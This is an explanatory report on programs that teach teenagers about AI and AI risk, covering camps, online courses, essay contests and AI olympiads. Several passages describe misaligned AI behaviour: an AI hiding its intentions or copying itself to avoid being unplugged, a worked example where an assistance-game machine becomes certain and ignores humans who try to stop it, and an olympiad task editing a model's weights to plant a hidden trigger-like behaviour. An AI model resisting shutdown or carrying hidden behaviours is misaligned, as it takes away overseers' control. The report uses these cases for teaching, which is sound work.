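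FABRIC has also changed how it describes the AI classes. *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, an earlier ESPR call for applicants, listed "AI safety" among the subjects, and so did WARP's page for March 2024. *Ages 16-21 apply to PAIR and ESPR*, FABRIC's call for 2025, listed "AI" instead. FABRIC's 2026 home page lists "AI evaluation", which means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. The rest of the list has stayed almost the same. Evaluation is a large part of safety work, so the new wording may refer to much the same classes.

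Students may learn more about AI safety from talking with staff than from scheduled classes. At ESPR, a student can sit next to an alignment researcher at dinner every night for ten days. Of the 11 staff ESPR lists, four work on making AI systems beneficial, aligned or easier to understand. They include Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, and Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. The other seven include a family therapist and a risk manager who worked on NASA's Mars sample return.

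### How PAIR differs

PAIR spends far more time on AI, but mostly on how it works. According to PAIR's *Curriculum*, students begin with information theory, optimization and Bayesian reasoning. They use these to study transformers, the type of neural network behind systems such as GPT, and then theories of the human mind such as predictive processing. That theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. Classes also compare human and artificial minds. Safety comes up at the end of the description, where PAIR promises to "cover some of the ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and humans.

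PAIR's format is more practical than ESPR's. On a typical day at the first three camps, students had a few classes in the morning and spent the afternoon and evening on projects or on activities led by staff and participants. One class, "Loss Landscapes", covers how a model's errors change as training adjusts its settings. Applicants need to know how to program something like a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, though PAIR tells those who can't that a motivated person can learn enough within days.

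PAIR's organizers want alumni to be able to follow current research, think about AI independently and come up with their own research ideas. These skills are as useful for a job building AI as they are for alignment research, which several of the people PAIR lists as past instructors do. Because the curriculum gives so little space to the reasons for worrying about AI, which path alumni choose probably depends on the conversations they have at the camp and afterwards.

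### What founders, brochures and alumni describe

Christiano's slides explain why the founders could care about AI risk and still run a camp that was mostly about other things. The founders wanted the people who build AI to be thoughtful, and believed they could identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers. By this reasoning, teaching a student to think carefully would serve their purpose if the student later went into AI, even if the student never took a class on risk. Open Philanthropy, which funded the camp, was "especially interested" in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and the issues important to it, including risks from advanced AI.

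The public description is much more general. SPARC's 2026 home page says the camp offers talented high school students a chance "to develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world". It mentions causal modeling, cognitive science, programming labs, periods of self-reflection, and visits from academics, CEOs and philanthropists. It doesn't mention AI, although SPARC's appeal to donors for the same summer's camp does. The two texts are consistent, but few applicants are likely to visit the donor site where the more informative one appears.

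The fullest account by a former student, Evan Chen's *Things SPARC*, resembles the description on the camp's home page. Chen attended in 2013 and 2014, returned as a counselor in 2015, and credited the camp with perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. Classes covered good posture and "aversion factoring", which means working out why one avoids something, such as exercise, and then fixing it. Students also practiced unfamiliar things to expand their comfort zones, and Chen learned to climb trees. He came away more reflective, more protective of his time and better at telling 90% confidence from 70%. He also became more willing to take unusual paths, such as essentially dropping out of high school to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which will not appeal to some parents.

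Chen's long list of what he learned includes neither AI risk nor effective altruism. In March 2018 he added a warning that the account now seemed "significantly less accurate", because his own views had changed and SPARC had changed direction substantially since 2015. He doesn't say what the new direction was, but it may have included more AI content, since the timing fits the 2015 proposal and the AI classes of 2016 and 2017. His post is good evidence about the early camps but a poor guide for anyone applying now.

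Chen also thought that what students take from SPARC depends on what they already care about, and said that many of the social skills it taught never stuck with him. If that is typical, a few hours on AI risk will mainly affect the students who arrive interested in it.

### Choices for an organizer

A broad curriculum suits students who don't yet know what they want to do, and it remains useful to those who never work on AI. It can also attract teenagers who would ignore an AI camp. With a narrower curriculum, students spend most of their time on a single technical subject, so they can get as far as a project of their own in only ten days. FABRIC runs both kinds of camp with one application form, although nobody can attend both in the same summer. An organizer who wants AI risk to be the main subject can copy the format of these camps but will have to find most of the curriculum elsewhere,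 because even PAIR treats risk as one topic among many.

The age range partly follows from the curriculum. ESPR used to accept students up to 20 and now stops at 19, while PAIR goes up to 21. Older students are more likely to know how to program, and they will reach the job market sooner, which matters to anyone who expects advanced AI soon. But a camp that houses 16-year-olds with 21-year-olds needs stricter rules and practices to protect minors from harm. PAIR may set a higher bar for applicants at either end of its range, to keep the group's skills and experience balanced. Neither camp takes anyone under 16, because the venue doesn't allow it.

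Former students are an obvious source of staff. They know what the camp is like for students, and Grossman's idea of optional classes shows how useful that can be. They also help a camp outlast its founders. SPARC says that if it ever closes, the most likely reason is that its instructors have moved on to other projects. One of ESPR's current instructors attended the 2016 camp and joined the staff the following year. But alumni who come back are the ones who enjoyed the camp, so they may not notice what put other students off, and the youngest are barely older than the students they look after. Hiring some people from outside, as ESPR has done with its therapist and a former preschool teacher, partly makes up for this. All staff need clearly defined jobs, which ESPR's volunteers did not have in 2017.

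Researchers who teach at a camp should not also have to run it. In early 2016, SPARC had no full-time staff, and Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, both graduate students in computer science or AI at the time, were handling logistics as well as teaching. Open Philanthropy's grant went partly toward a logistics manager, so that the two researchers could spend more time on other work. If a camp's instructors do safety research during the rest of the year, a logistics manager is probably the first position to fill, because running the camp would otherwise take time from the research it is meant to encourage.

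## Running an online course or research fellowship

An online program takes much less time from the adults who run it than a camp does. When Leaf recruited facilitators in 2024, it asked each to host a weekly call with about five students for five weeks, which most people can fit around a degree or a job. Leaf had originally raised money to teach its subject courses in person over weekends, but it ran them online instead because its first online courses had gone fairly well and feedback suggested that meeting in person wouldn't raise demand enough to justify the cost.

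Online, Leaf teaches a set curriculum to small groups, while Non-Trivial helps students carry out their own projects.

### How a Leaf course works

Students take one of four courses, each requiring about five hours a week for five weeks, according to Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Do you know exceptional high school students?*, a call for applicants. In winter 2026, one course was "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI". The other three applied mathematics to ethics, biology to the wellbeing of people and the planet, and history to humanity's future.

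Each week, students work through readings and videos in their own time, hand in an activity such as a problem sheet, and discuss the material on a group call. They also do projects, ask outside experts questions, and earn a certificate if they finish the course. Their mentors are students at leading universities. The winter and autumn 2026 cohorts each span six calendar weeks, which presumably gives students who fall behind time to catch up.

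The format can vary. In early 2024 the history course included a weekly essay competition. For the AI course, Jamie Harris, Leaf's managing director at the time, put far less work into the curriculum to test whether that would be enough, and students still rated the course highly. Organizers may not need to write much original material, though high ratings don't measure how much students learned.

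Harris was also pleased with the former students who came back to lead groups. Leaf estimated that they would allow each course to grow by half from one cohort to the next without hiring outside facilitators. The 368 students who enrolled in winter 2026 would have filled about 74 groups of five. Leaf and Non-Trivial had a combined 42 young staff in 2026, so either many facilitators led more than one group or the groups have grown.

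Time zones are harder to deal with. After Leaf opened admission worldwide, some students struggled to attend calls. In winter, a 9 p.m. call in London is at 4 p.m. in New York and 2:30 a.m. in Delhi. Leaf had told applicants that it catered mainly to US and UK time zones, and it now considers flexible scheduling a priority. Organizers who recruit worldwide will need facilitators in several regions.

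Applicants whom Leaf rejects can still take a course on their own. In winter 2026, 657 of these "Independent Learners" finished, about twice as many as earned certificates in the taught courses. They were only about one in five of the rejected applicants, but many of the others probably never started. An organizer who has already prepared the material can reach these students at very little extra cost.

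### "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI" week by week

The AI course on Leaf's learning platform has 59 lessons and 6.5 hours of video. It starts with a short introduction, which includes three options for a personalized AI advisor, followed by five weekly units. This version dates from when the course was free. Leaf has probably updated it since, but the 2026 course has the same name and length.

The first week is about AI itself. Students learn what a neural network is and what drives AI progress, and consider why AI might be the next industrial revolution. They also learn what pioneers of the field expect and compare utopian and dystopian outcomes. Organizers who borrow this syllabus will have to rewrite the lesson on trends most often because it goes out of date fastest.

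In the second week, students learn how AI systems go wrong. They start with specification gaming and instrumental convergence, then cover bias, AI ethics and deepfakes. They then test some of the problems that come up in training a model for themselves. Covering both kinds of harm in the same week helps with teaching because students can see deepfakes for themselves, while the argument about instrumental convergence is mostly about systems more capable than the ones they use.

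The third week is the most contentious. Students consider whether AI could wipe out humanity, whether it could do so this century, and what experts think. They then choose a topic in AI safety to explore further. Another lesson, on "AI-enhanced dystopia", covers bad futures in which humanity survives.

This week also includes a lesson on common objections, starting with whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence would give a sufficiently capable system a reason to prevent this, perhaps by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. This reply assumes that the system plans ahead to achieve a goal and can resist. A student who doubts either assumption has a reasonable objection, and a good facilitator will spend time on it.

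The fourth week covers technical work on the problem. One lesson introduces interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and another compares empirical and theoretical approaches. The rest of the week is mostly about careers and about competitions that build AI skills.

The fifth week covers governance, starting with the deployment problem, which is how a cautious AI developer should act when moving too fast could cause a disaster but moving too slowly could let a careless rival get ahead. Later lessons cover national and international rules, the danger that AI could leave everyone extremely vulnerable, and the debate over pausing AI development. The week's guest speaker was Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. An organizer who invites a campaigner for a pause should also invite an opponent, so that students hear each side from someone who believes it.

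The course moves quickly from the argument for worrying about AI to what students can do about it. Of the 22 items in the last two weeks, nine are about careers, degrees, competitions or other ways to help. This suits students who are convinced by the end of the third week but leaves the others with much less to do. Judging by the lesson titles, the course mostly presents counterarguments as questions for it to answer. An organizer could fix this by asking every student to write the best argument against their own view before the lessons on careers begin.

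Some students keep working after the course. In 2024, Leaf offered mentorship and grants of up to £1,000 for follow-up projects, according to STEM Learning. At the time, alumni were researching AI risks that had interested them and making a podcast about effective altruism and its limitations. Others were taking BlueDot Impact's AI safety course in a group of only Leaf alumni.

### How a Non-Trivial project develops

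Non-Trivial chooses its Fellows from students who take its shorter, four-week course, the Research Foundations Program. Students work through weekly worksheets, join introductory calls and talk on Discord, according to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, a page in a directory of student opportunities. They examine their own values, research and rank global problems, and plan a career. Those who finish receive a certificate and a free book.

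The summer Fellowship lasts eight weeks. Borderless' *Research Fellows Program* describes the stages of a project, which students can do alone or in a team:

1. Find a project.
2. Study the problem in depth.
3. Refine the idea.
4. Build a proof of concept, a first version that shows whether the idea could work.
5. Improve it over several rounds.
6. Present it at a Demo Day.

A facilitator mentors each student throughout. The first three stages are worth the time because a student who picks an impossible question can't make up for it by working harder in the seventh week. In 2024, Non-Trivial rewrote three worksheets to help students choose better projects, and students' ratings of the worksheets rose. Students rated the chat community and question sessions with speakers as the most useful parts of the Fellowship. The speakers included the philosopher Peter Singer and the deep learning pioneer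 Yoshua Bengio.

Online fellowships can run short of staff too. Non-Trivial planned to take 350 Fellows that year but canceled two of its three cohorts to focus on hiring, and 132 Fellows graduated.

Non-Trivial has also changed how it pays students. Every student in the first Fellowship, in 2023, received a $500 scholarship, and the best projects competed for prizes. Fellows can now apply for project grants of up to $1,000. In 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf awarded Fellows $21,000 in grants, $42,000 in scholarships and $7,000 in special prizes. The $70,000 total would have been about enough to give each of the 137 Fellows $500. Grants and prizes direct more of the money to strong projects, but a guaranteed payment is more useful to a student who would otherwise need a summer job.

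The Fellowship's timing has also improved. When McIntyre announced the first Fellowship, a commenter pointed out that it fell during the school year, when British and other European students can't risk lower grades. The Fellowship now takes place between June and August, while Research Foundations, which takes less time, is still held during the school year.

The strongest Fellows can continue as Research Scholars. In 2025, Scholars worked at least ten hours a week for 12 weeks with an experienced researcher, according to Borderless' *Research Scholars Program*. This gives students time to learn research methods, analyze data and write up the results as an academic paper, which few could do in eight weeks while also choosing a topic.

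Leaf can also lead to Non-Trivial. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates to Research Foundations. Twenty had not applied on their own. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23, then accepted them because they had done well at Leaf. An application test can evidently miss students who do good work over five weeks, and an organizer who runs both a course and a fellowship can give them a second chance.

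### What students work on

One team in the second Fellowship wrote a policy proposal on information security at leading AI companies, aiming to reduce the risk that someone would steal, leak or destroy an advanced model. Theft is a safety problem even if the model is well aligned, because the thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. The team produced recommendations and a supporting list of promising security practices. It won $17,000, including first prize in both the main competition and a separate AI governance challenge.

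A Fellow in the July 2024 cohort took a similar approach to biosecurity. The student found that few laws and regulations covered private biological laboratories, and proposed new rules. Policy projects like these suit an eight-week program because students need little equipment and can find a gap in the rules by reading. But testing whether the proposed rules would work takes much longer.

AI safety is one of many subjects Fellows choose. None of the seven example projects in Non-Trivial's review of 2024 was about AI safety. They included a forecast for dengue fever, a psychological scale for "scout mindset" (the habit of trying to see things as they are) and a way to detect plant diseases using machine learning.

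This range of subjects is partly deliberate. Non-Trivial said in an earlier job advertisement that it considered the world's most pressing problems to be "currently existential risks like advanced AI". In 2024 it reviewed whether students were forming their own views, particularly about ideas from EA. It then added more criticism of EA to its curriculum, held events on the subject and stopped favoring particular causes when awarding prizes. One of its main goals for 2025 was for students to feel free to choose the problem they researched. Funders of this kind of fellowship will therefore also pay for a good deal of work on subjects other than AI safety.

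Non-Trivial recruited judges with expertise in the students' subjects for its Demo Days, held from August 11 to 13, 2026. Alongside the $10,000 scholarships, outside organizations sponsored eight special awards in their own fields. Four of the sponsors work mainly on AI: METR (which tests what AI systems can do), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, MATS and BlueDot. Awards like these let an organizer encourage AI safety projects without putting students who choose other topics, such as dengue fever, at a disadvantage for the main prizes.

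Project quality varies. At the 2024 Demo Day, 18% of projects scored above 8 out of 10, and Non-Trivial aimed to raise this to 30% the following year. Its staff gave the scores, with input from experts. Switching to outside judges would make the scores more credible, but they may mark more harshly, which would make it hard to tell whether the projects had improved.

### Who finishes, and why more do

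Non-Trivial and Leaf report that 76% of Leaf's summer 2026 students completed their course, compared with 87% in the winter. These figures almost certainly have different denominators, so they don't show that completion fell. In the summer, Leaf accepted about 480 students and 364 of them (76%) finished. The winter figure counts only the 368 students who enrolled, of whom 320 finished. Leaf had accepted roughly 440 students that winter, so the completion rate among accepted students was 73%.

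The table shows both rates where they can be calculated. Leaf's 2025 rate among accepted students assumes that 92% of them enrolled and that 68% of those who enrolled finished.

| Program | Accepted | Finished | Share of enrolled | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, summer 2025 | – | – | 68% | About 63% |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | About 440 | 320 | 87% | About 73% |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | About 480 | 364 | – | 76% |
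| Research Foundations, 2026 | 532 | 417 | – | 78% |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship, 2026 | 137 | 125 | – | 91% |

Leaf's completion rate rose by 19 percentage points in winter 2026, mostly because fewer students quit partway through. In the previous cohort, 25% of students submitted between one and three of the five activities and then stopped. In winter 2026 only 8% did, which accounts for 17 of the 19 points. Leaf credits clearer messages to students and smoother handling of feedback and weekly submissions. Every course improved by at least ten points, so one unusually good course can't explain the change.

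Leaf's explanation is plausible, because a reminder or prompt feedback might bring back a student who stopped after two weeks' work. But Leaf had also started charging tuition and admitting students from outside Britain, and families who had paid may have encouraged their children to finish. The share of accepted students who enrolled also fell, from 92% to 84%, and some of those who never started might otherwise have dropped out in the second week. As a share of all accepted students, completion still rose by about ten percentage points, a substantial improvement.

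An organizer can try the easiest part of Leaf's approach by recording each week's submissions and writing to students as soon as they miss one. A student who has missed two weeks of a five-week course has to do three weeks' work at once to catch up.

The completion rate for Research Foundations rose by about seven percentage points from 2025 to 2026. The 2026 students had scored higher on the application puzzles than any earlier group, and Non-Trivial had for the first time excluded applicants it caught being dishonest. The rise may therefore be partly due to a change in which students were admitted, though better teaching may also have helped.

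The Fellowship's 91% completion rate is also largely due to selection, since Fellows have already been through Research Foundations. The rate was nearly as high in 2024, when 132 of about 150 Fellows graduated. Of the 532 students Non-Trivial accepted into the first stage, 125, or fewer than a quarter, finished a Fellowship project in 2026. Running the program in stages is sensible because students who lose interest mostly leave before anyone has spent eight weeks mentoring them.

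### Teaching through a school subject or a cause

An organizer can advertise a course on AI risk, or advertise a school subject and show students how to apply it to global problems. Leaf tested both approaches in early 2024, when it offered mathematics, history and AI courses at the same time. Leaf reports that the mathematics course drew five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. Given 1,563 applications in total, that is about 1,200 for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history.

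Harris took this as support for teaching through subjects, but it is weak evidence for subject courses in general, because history is also a school subject and attracted half as many applicants as AI. The result shows that one mathematics course was very popular. Mathematics is the most popular A-level in England, and a course that combines it with ethics is unusual. Leaf had also advertised the history course to much the same audience a few months earlier, and Harris suspected that some potential applicants had switched to mathematics. By summer 2026, Leaf had replaced the history course with "Policy, Power, and Progress", which covered philosophy, economics and law as well as history.

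After the 2024 courses, 68% of the AI students signed up for a further program, compared with 32% of the mathematics and history students. Some of the difference is probably due to who applied, since teenagers who choose a course on the dangers of AI are likely to care about the subject already. The further programs also included one on AI safety, an obvious next step for the AI students. But they could also move to the mathematics course, so not all of the 68% went on to study AI further.

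The better choice of course depends on whether the organizer is short of places or good applicants. With 50 places and plenty of good applicants, an AI course at the 2024 rates would produce 34 students who wanted to continue, compared with 16 from a mathematics course. If there are too few good applicants to fill the places, the mathematics course's much larger audience matters more. Leaf was in this position in 2026, when it said that reaching more top students was the only obvious obstacle to growth. A mathematics course may also have a larger counterfactual effect on each student who takes up AI safety, because it reaches people who would not have looked for a course on AI.

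The 2024 figures come from a single round of applications to only three courses in Britain. Teenagers use AI far more now, so an AI course might attract a larger share of applicants. An organizer can find out by advertising both kinds of course to the same schools and counting the applications before writing either curriculum in full. The advertisements should make clear what each course will cover, or the results will show only which title teenagers prefer.

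## Setting a competition: essay prizes, quizzes and AI olympiads

A contest can reach teenagers who would not sign up for a five-week course. The organizer announces a question, a deadline and a prize, and students do most of the learning on their own. But they will practice whatever earns points, so what a contest teaches about AI risk depends mostly on how the organizer scores it.

### Contests about existential risk

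The Eon Essay Contest offered a top prize of $15,000 for an essay of up to 1,200 words on *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. High school, undergraduate and graduate students from any country could enter, and could ask for a free copy of the book if they had no other way to get one. Neha Singh ran the contest with money from Open Philanthropy. According to Singh's *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice*, most entrants were likely to be 16 or older, and the organizers especially wanted to reach students unfamiliar with effective altruism.

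Reading a whole book takes much longer than listening to a talk at school, and entrants also had to write about what they read. How much they learned about AI is less certain. Ord considers unaligned AI the greatest risk of the coming century, with a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but the book also covers asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A student can hardly discuss more than one of these well in 1,200 words.

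The Pivotal Essay Contest was open only to high school students, who competed for a share of $25,000 by writing 1,000 to 2,000 words on one of three questions, about future generations, AI policy or ethics. *Introducing Pivotal, an essay contest on global problems for high school students* explains that many existing contests reward summarizing a field and writing in an academic style, while Pivotal's organizers wanted original thinking. Many of the students the organizers surveyed saw the prize as a kind of scholarship. Since entrants chose their question, only those who picked AI policy had to learn anything about it. Pivotal recruited graders who knew the philosophy of the long-term future, AI safety or policy. They can spot a shallow answer but may also prefer essays that agree with them, so such a contest needs a few graders who are skeptical of the cause.

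Prometheus Science Bowl, a quiz for high school students, added a category on existential risk to introduce talented students to the subject. It planned to draw a quarter of the category's questions from AI, a quarter from biosecurity, and an eighth each from nuclear weapons, climate change, other risks, and statistics and reasoning. The US National Science Bowl has six categories. If Prometheus used those six plus existential risk, all weighted equally, only one in 28 of the quiz's questions would have been about AI.

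Quiz questions need short answers that nobody can dispute. Such questions can test whether students know what instrumental convergence means or can apply Bayes' rule, but not whether they can find the weak point in an argument. Students who followed Prometheus's reading list would have learned more, since it goes from a Vox article on AI risk to technical work on alignment. But the AI readings all come from people who take the risk seriously, even though Prometheus acknowledges that many people outside the field question these beliefs.

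None of the three contests appears to be running now. Pivotal's deadline was in October 2023, and a later commenter could not open its website. The announcements for Eon and Prometheus's risk category each describe a single year. Non-Trivial's prizes for student projects are the closest thing still running, but only its Fellows can win them.

Anyone who revives the essay contests will have to deal with chatbots, which can now write a competent 1,200-word essay on *The Precipice* in seconds. A short interview with each finalist would show who had read the book. The organizer will also need something to offer entrants afterwards, because the talks and workshops in Low's review rarely had a lasting effect without follow-up. Singh offered to send entrants information about other people's outreach programs, and doing so costs almost nothing.

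### Turning alignment into a contest question

It is harder to write a question that gets a beginner to think about alignment itself. For a talent search, Akash Wasil's team wanted one that would suit bright high school and college students. In Wasil's *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, the team offered $500 for a new way to present the problem and $20 for a link to a useful existing one.

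The team started with a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: how could someone get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else? The puzzle combines two of the central difficulties of alignment, which are getting a very capable system to pursue a chosen goal at all, and getting it to do so without side effects while letting people switch it off. Noticing these difficulties unprompted shows real insight. But the team worried that many contestants would get lost in molecular biology, and that few answers short of a full solution would be impressive.

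Wasil's team therefore wanted a question that they could explain in a few sentences and that students could answer well in a few hours without knowing machine learning. They considered the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Children understand the story at once, but they may not see the connection to AI, and older students may find it childish.

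A commenter proposed asking students to criticize an existing idea instead. One of the draft questions is why assistance games, a proposal by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, aren't an adequate solution to alignment. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

A good answer could first explain why the idea is attractive. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If the machine first checks with a person who will stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so it has a reason to let people stop it. The answer could then show how this reason disappears. If the machine misreads people's behavior and becomes certain that the plan is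 worth 10, it gains nothing by checking. If it also estimates that people mistakenly stop one good plan in ten, checking is worth only 9, so it does better by ignoring them.

This question meets most of the team's criteria, although students need to do some reading first. A student can find one flaw and explain it well without solving alignment, and graders can check whether the flaw is real. The commenter suggested judging technical insight and research aptitude rather than writing quality. Another of the commenter's questions asks why alignment is an important problem and how students could help solve it through their careers. This question is weaker because a student who doubts that alignment is important has little to write. The organizer would learn more by asking whether alignment is an important problem.

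Essay contests on AI ethics can leave out safety altogether. Carlow University's ethics center offered a first prize of $1,200 in its 2022–23 contest for students in the last two years of high school, described in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Entrants had to discuss whether an AI could be a person, how anyone would know and what rights it would have. They also had to draw on the history of ethical thought and give at least one practical example of an ethical concern about AI. An essay that applied Kant's ethics to a conscious robot and included a paragraph on biased hiring software would meet every requirement.

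Carlow's prompt rewards careful thought about a serious subject, what people might owe to AI systems, but a student could win without knowing why a system might pursue a goal nobody intended. To test that knowledge, the university could have replaced the practical example with a request to describe one such failure, propose a remedy and explain how the remedy might fail.

### What the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence tests

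The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has many more resources than these contests and a very different purpose. The LERAI Foundation, a Bulgarian nonprofit, founded it as an AI equivalent of the mathematics and informatics olympiads. Nearly 200 students took part in the first one, in Bulgaria in August 2024, according to IOAI. The third, in Kazakhstan in August 2026, had 473 students from 108 countries, according to TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

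IOAI emphasizes ethics when describing itself. One goal in its regulations is to foster a worldwide dialogue on AI's "opportunities and ethical challenges", and its core values include "Responsible and Impactful AI for Good". Contestants take an oath to compete honestly and to collaborate with AI "in the most ethical manner".

Very little of this appears in the contest. The table counts the items that concern ethics, safety, alignment or robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs). It covers IOAI's 2026 syllabus, its past tasks, and the criteria for new tasks in its *Call For Tasks* for 2027. For comparison, it also covers Poland's national olympiad, using tasks from a community collection, *awesome ioai tasks*, and a federal contest for American schoolchildren, using questions from the White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Guidebook for Participation* (2025).

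| Contest material | Items | On ethics, safety, robustness or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IOAI 2026 syllabus, subtopics | 60 | 0 |
| IOAI 2024 scientific tasks, at home and on site | 6 | 0 |
| IOAI 2025 individual tasks | 6 | 0 |
| IOAI 2027 criteria for choosing tasks | 6 | 0 |
| Polish AI Olympiad, tasks listed for three editions | 21 | 4 |
| Presidential AI Challenge, questions for proposals | 11 | 1 |
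| Presidential AI Challenge, questions for working projects | 11 | 2 |

The 2026 syllabus ranges from Python basics to image generators and audio models, and any topic it doesn't list is excluded. Some of the listed skills are useful for safety work, such as measuring a model's errors and checking that it works on new data. But the syllabus omits reinforcement learning, the source of many well-known examples of specification gaming.

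The zeros for tasks are based partly on titles and short descriptions. IOAI has published the 2025 tasks, which include counting chickens, matching restroom icons and authenticating antique paintings. The task closest to the misuse of AI that year was detecting synthetic speech. It was part of GAITE, an easier contest for countries new to science olympiads, which only 16 students entered. Before the 2026 olympiad, IOAI's *AI Model Track* described the coming problems as similar in nature to those of 2025.

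In practice, the oath is mostly about cheating. At the 2025 olympiad, students could ask a small AI model for help, but the rules banned every other chatbot and coding assistant. Yova Kementchedjhieva of the scientific committee explains in MBZUAI's *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025) that the committee chose a weak model so that students would not ask it to solve whole tasks. A contestant can keep the oath by following these rules without considering whom an AI system might harm.

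IOAI addresses ethics mainly through its practical round and conference, according to *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In the practical round, now called the Team Challenge, students made a pop star's album cover and music video in 2024 and programmed robots in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 program also included international discussions, according to Astana Hub (2026). Students may well have learned something about ethics there, but under the 2025 rules only the individual contest counts toward medals, so a national coach with limited time has little reason to prepare a team to discuss ethics.

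### A cow, a hydrant and a hidden change

One IOAI task from 2024 is closer to AI safety than its description suggests. At home, students had to alter an image generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it drew a zebra when asked for a giraffe and vice versa, without changing the prompts. At the olympiad, they had to make the same model draw both a cow and a fire hydrant whenever someone asked for a cow.

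A student who solves this task has learned that anyone who can edit a model's weights can change what it does without altering the user's request. Someone who tested the altered model only on dogs and horses would never see a hydrant. Security researchers call a hidden behavior a backdoor if it appears only in response to a particular trigger, and a criminal could plant a much more harmful one. A developer can use similar methods to remove a dangerous ability.

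The task rewards students for making the change, but doesn't require them to find a change someone else made, check what else it affected or consider who might misuse the technique. A teacher can add these steps by having two teams alter copies of the same model, exchange them and look for each other's changes. Each team then learns how hard it is to inspect a model without being told what is wrong with it.

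Coaches can also use IOAI's marking as an analogy for specification gaming, in which the measured score improves but the thing people care about does not. During the contest, students see their scores on one set of data, but their final marks come from another. A student who adjusts a model until it does well on the visible data can lose to someone whose model has learned the real pattern.

Safety researchers can also propose tasks for the 2027 olympiad. A task has to fit the syllabus, run in under ten minutes on a modest graphics processor and resist standard methods. Finding and removing a backdoor in a small image classifier could meet all three conditions. The scientific committee updates the syllabus every year, and adding one line on robustness would probably affect how teams in many countries prepare. A funder who wants to reach young AI talent might therefore achieve more by working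 with the committee than by starting a new contest.

AI systems attempted the students' tasks in a separate contest in 2026. Each system had to write a short technical report on every problem, and IOAI (2026) promised to publish the reports with a ranking. Teachers could use the reports to have students practice checking an AI system's account of its own work, a skill safety researchers also need.

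### Poland's olympiad and the Presidential AI Challenge

The Polish tasks, four of which deal with weaknesses in real AI systems, show that an olympiad can cover some of safety without a separate ethics paper. IOAI's *Educational Resources* lists adversarial attacks among the topics of the first edition, in 2024. In an adversarial attack, someone makes a small change to an input, such as altering a few pixels, that causes a model to misclassify it. Other Polish tasks have asked students to recognize images unlike those a model was trained on, to detect when a language model makes things up, and to generate explanations of credit scores.

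But these tasks don't cover the reasons to expect more capable systems to be dangerous, and students may not realize that people work on such problems to make AI safer. The share of tasks related to safety also changes from year to year, and none of the five listed for the online stage that ended in January 2026 is about safety or ethics.

Tasks on similar technical subjects can reward opposite goals. One task at the 2025 Asia-Pacific olympiad asked students to produce AI-written text that would get past detectors. Security researchers do this to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a contestant could get full marks without thinking about how to fix the detectors. Adding a second part in which students improve the detectors would also teach them to fix the weaknesses they find.

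The Presidential AI Challenge is about applying AI. President Trump ordered it in April 2025 with the goal of "maintaining America's global dominance" in AI, and the White House also promises early training in responsible use in its guidebook. Teams of up to four high school students either proposed an AI solution to a problem in their community or built one, and each member of a national winning team received $10,000. At least three judges scored each entry with detailed rubrics.

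The guidebook's questions for entrants give some idea of what the organizers considered important. For proposals, only one question covers responsibility, along with clarity, realism and effectiveness. Teams that built something also had to consider how they tested the accuracy of any AI output and what they learned about responsible use. These questions are useful, but a team could answer them all without considering how somebody might misuse its project or what would happen to a person if the system made a mistake about them.

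Both matter for the 2026 winners, whom the White House (2026) announced in June. The winning high school proposal would use computer vision to identify hotel rooms in criminal investigations. If such a system compared a photograph with a million rooms and wrongly matched only one in 10,000, it would return about 100 wrong rooms along with the right one. Police who didn't know this could easily suspect an innocent guest. The winning high school project in the other track helps visually impaired people find their way through cities, where a mistake could send someone into traffic. Both teams may have dealt with these dangers well, but the guidebook's questions didn't specifically require them to.

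According to Education Week (2026), experts similarly doubted that the challenge taught students the basic concepts they need to use and build AI responsibly, and one pointed out that many entries dealt with sensitive topics. The organizers could ask every team to describe the worst plausible mistake its system could make and how anyone would notice it.

### Why ethics is hard to grade

Olympiads need marks that students from a hundred countries will accept. In its contest rules, IOAI (2025) does this by comparing each student's model with a simple baseline and a very good solution:

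Score = 100 × (student's result − baseline) ÷ (maximum − baseline)

The maximum is the higher of the best contestant's result and 90% of the scientific committee's own result. In IOAI's example, the baseline is 60% accuracy, the committee's solution reaches 95% and the best contestant reaches 90%. Since 90% of 95% is 85.5%, the maximum is the contestant's 90%. A student whose model is 85% accurate therefore gets 100 × (85 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 83.3 points.

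The formula is fair and quick, but it can hide serious faults. Suppose a test has 900 pictures of people from a large group and 100 from a small one. One student's model is right 85% of the time for both groups. Another student's model is right about 810 people in the large group but only 40 in the small one. Both models get 850 pictures right, so both students earn 83.3 points, although the second model is wrong about most people in the small group.

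Organizers can fix this by scoring each model on its accuracy for the group for which it is less accurate. With the same baseline and maximum, the first student would keep 83.3 points and the second would fall below the baseline. A task can also test robustness by scoring models on altered or unfamiliar images. Computers can mark these parts of safety as easily as anything else in an olympiad.

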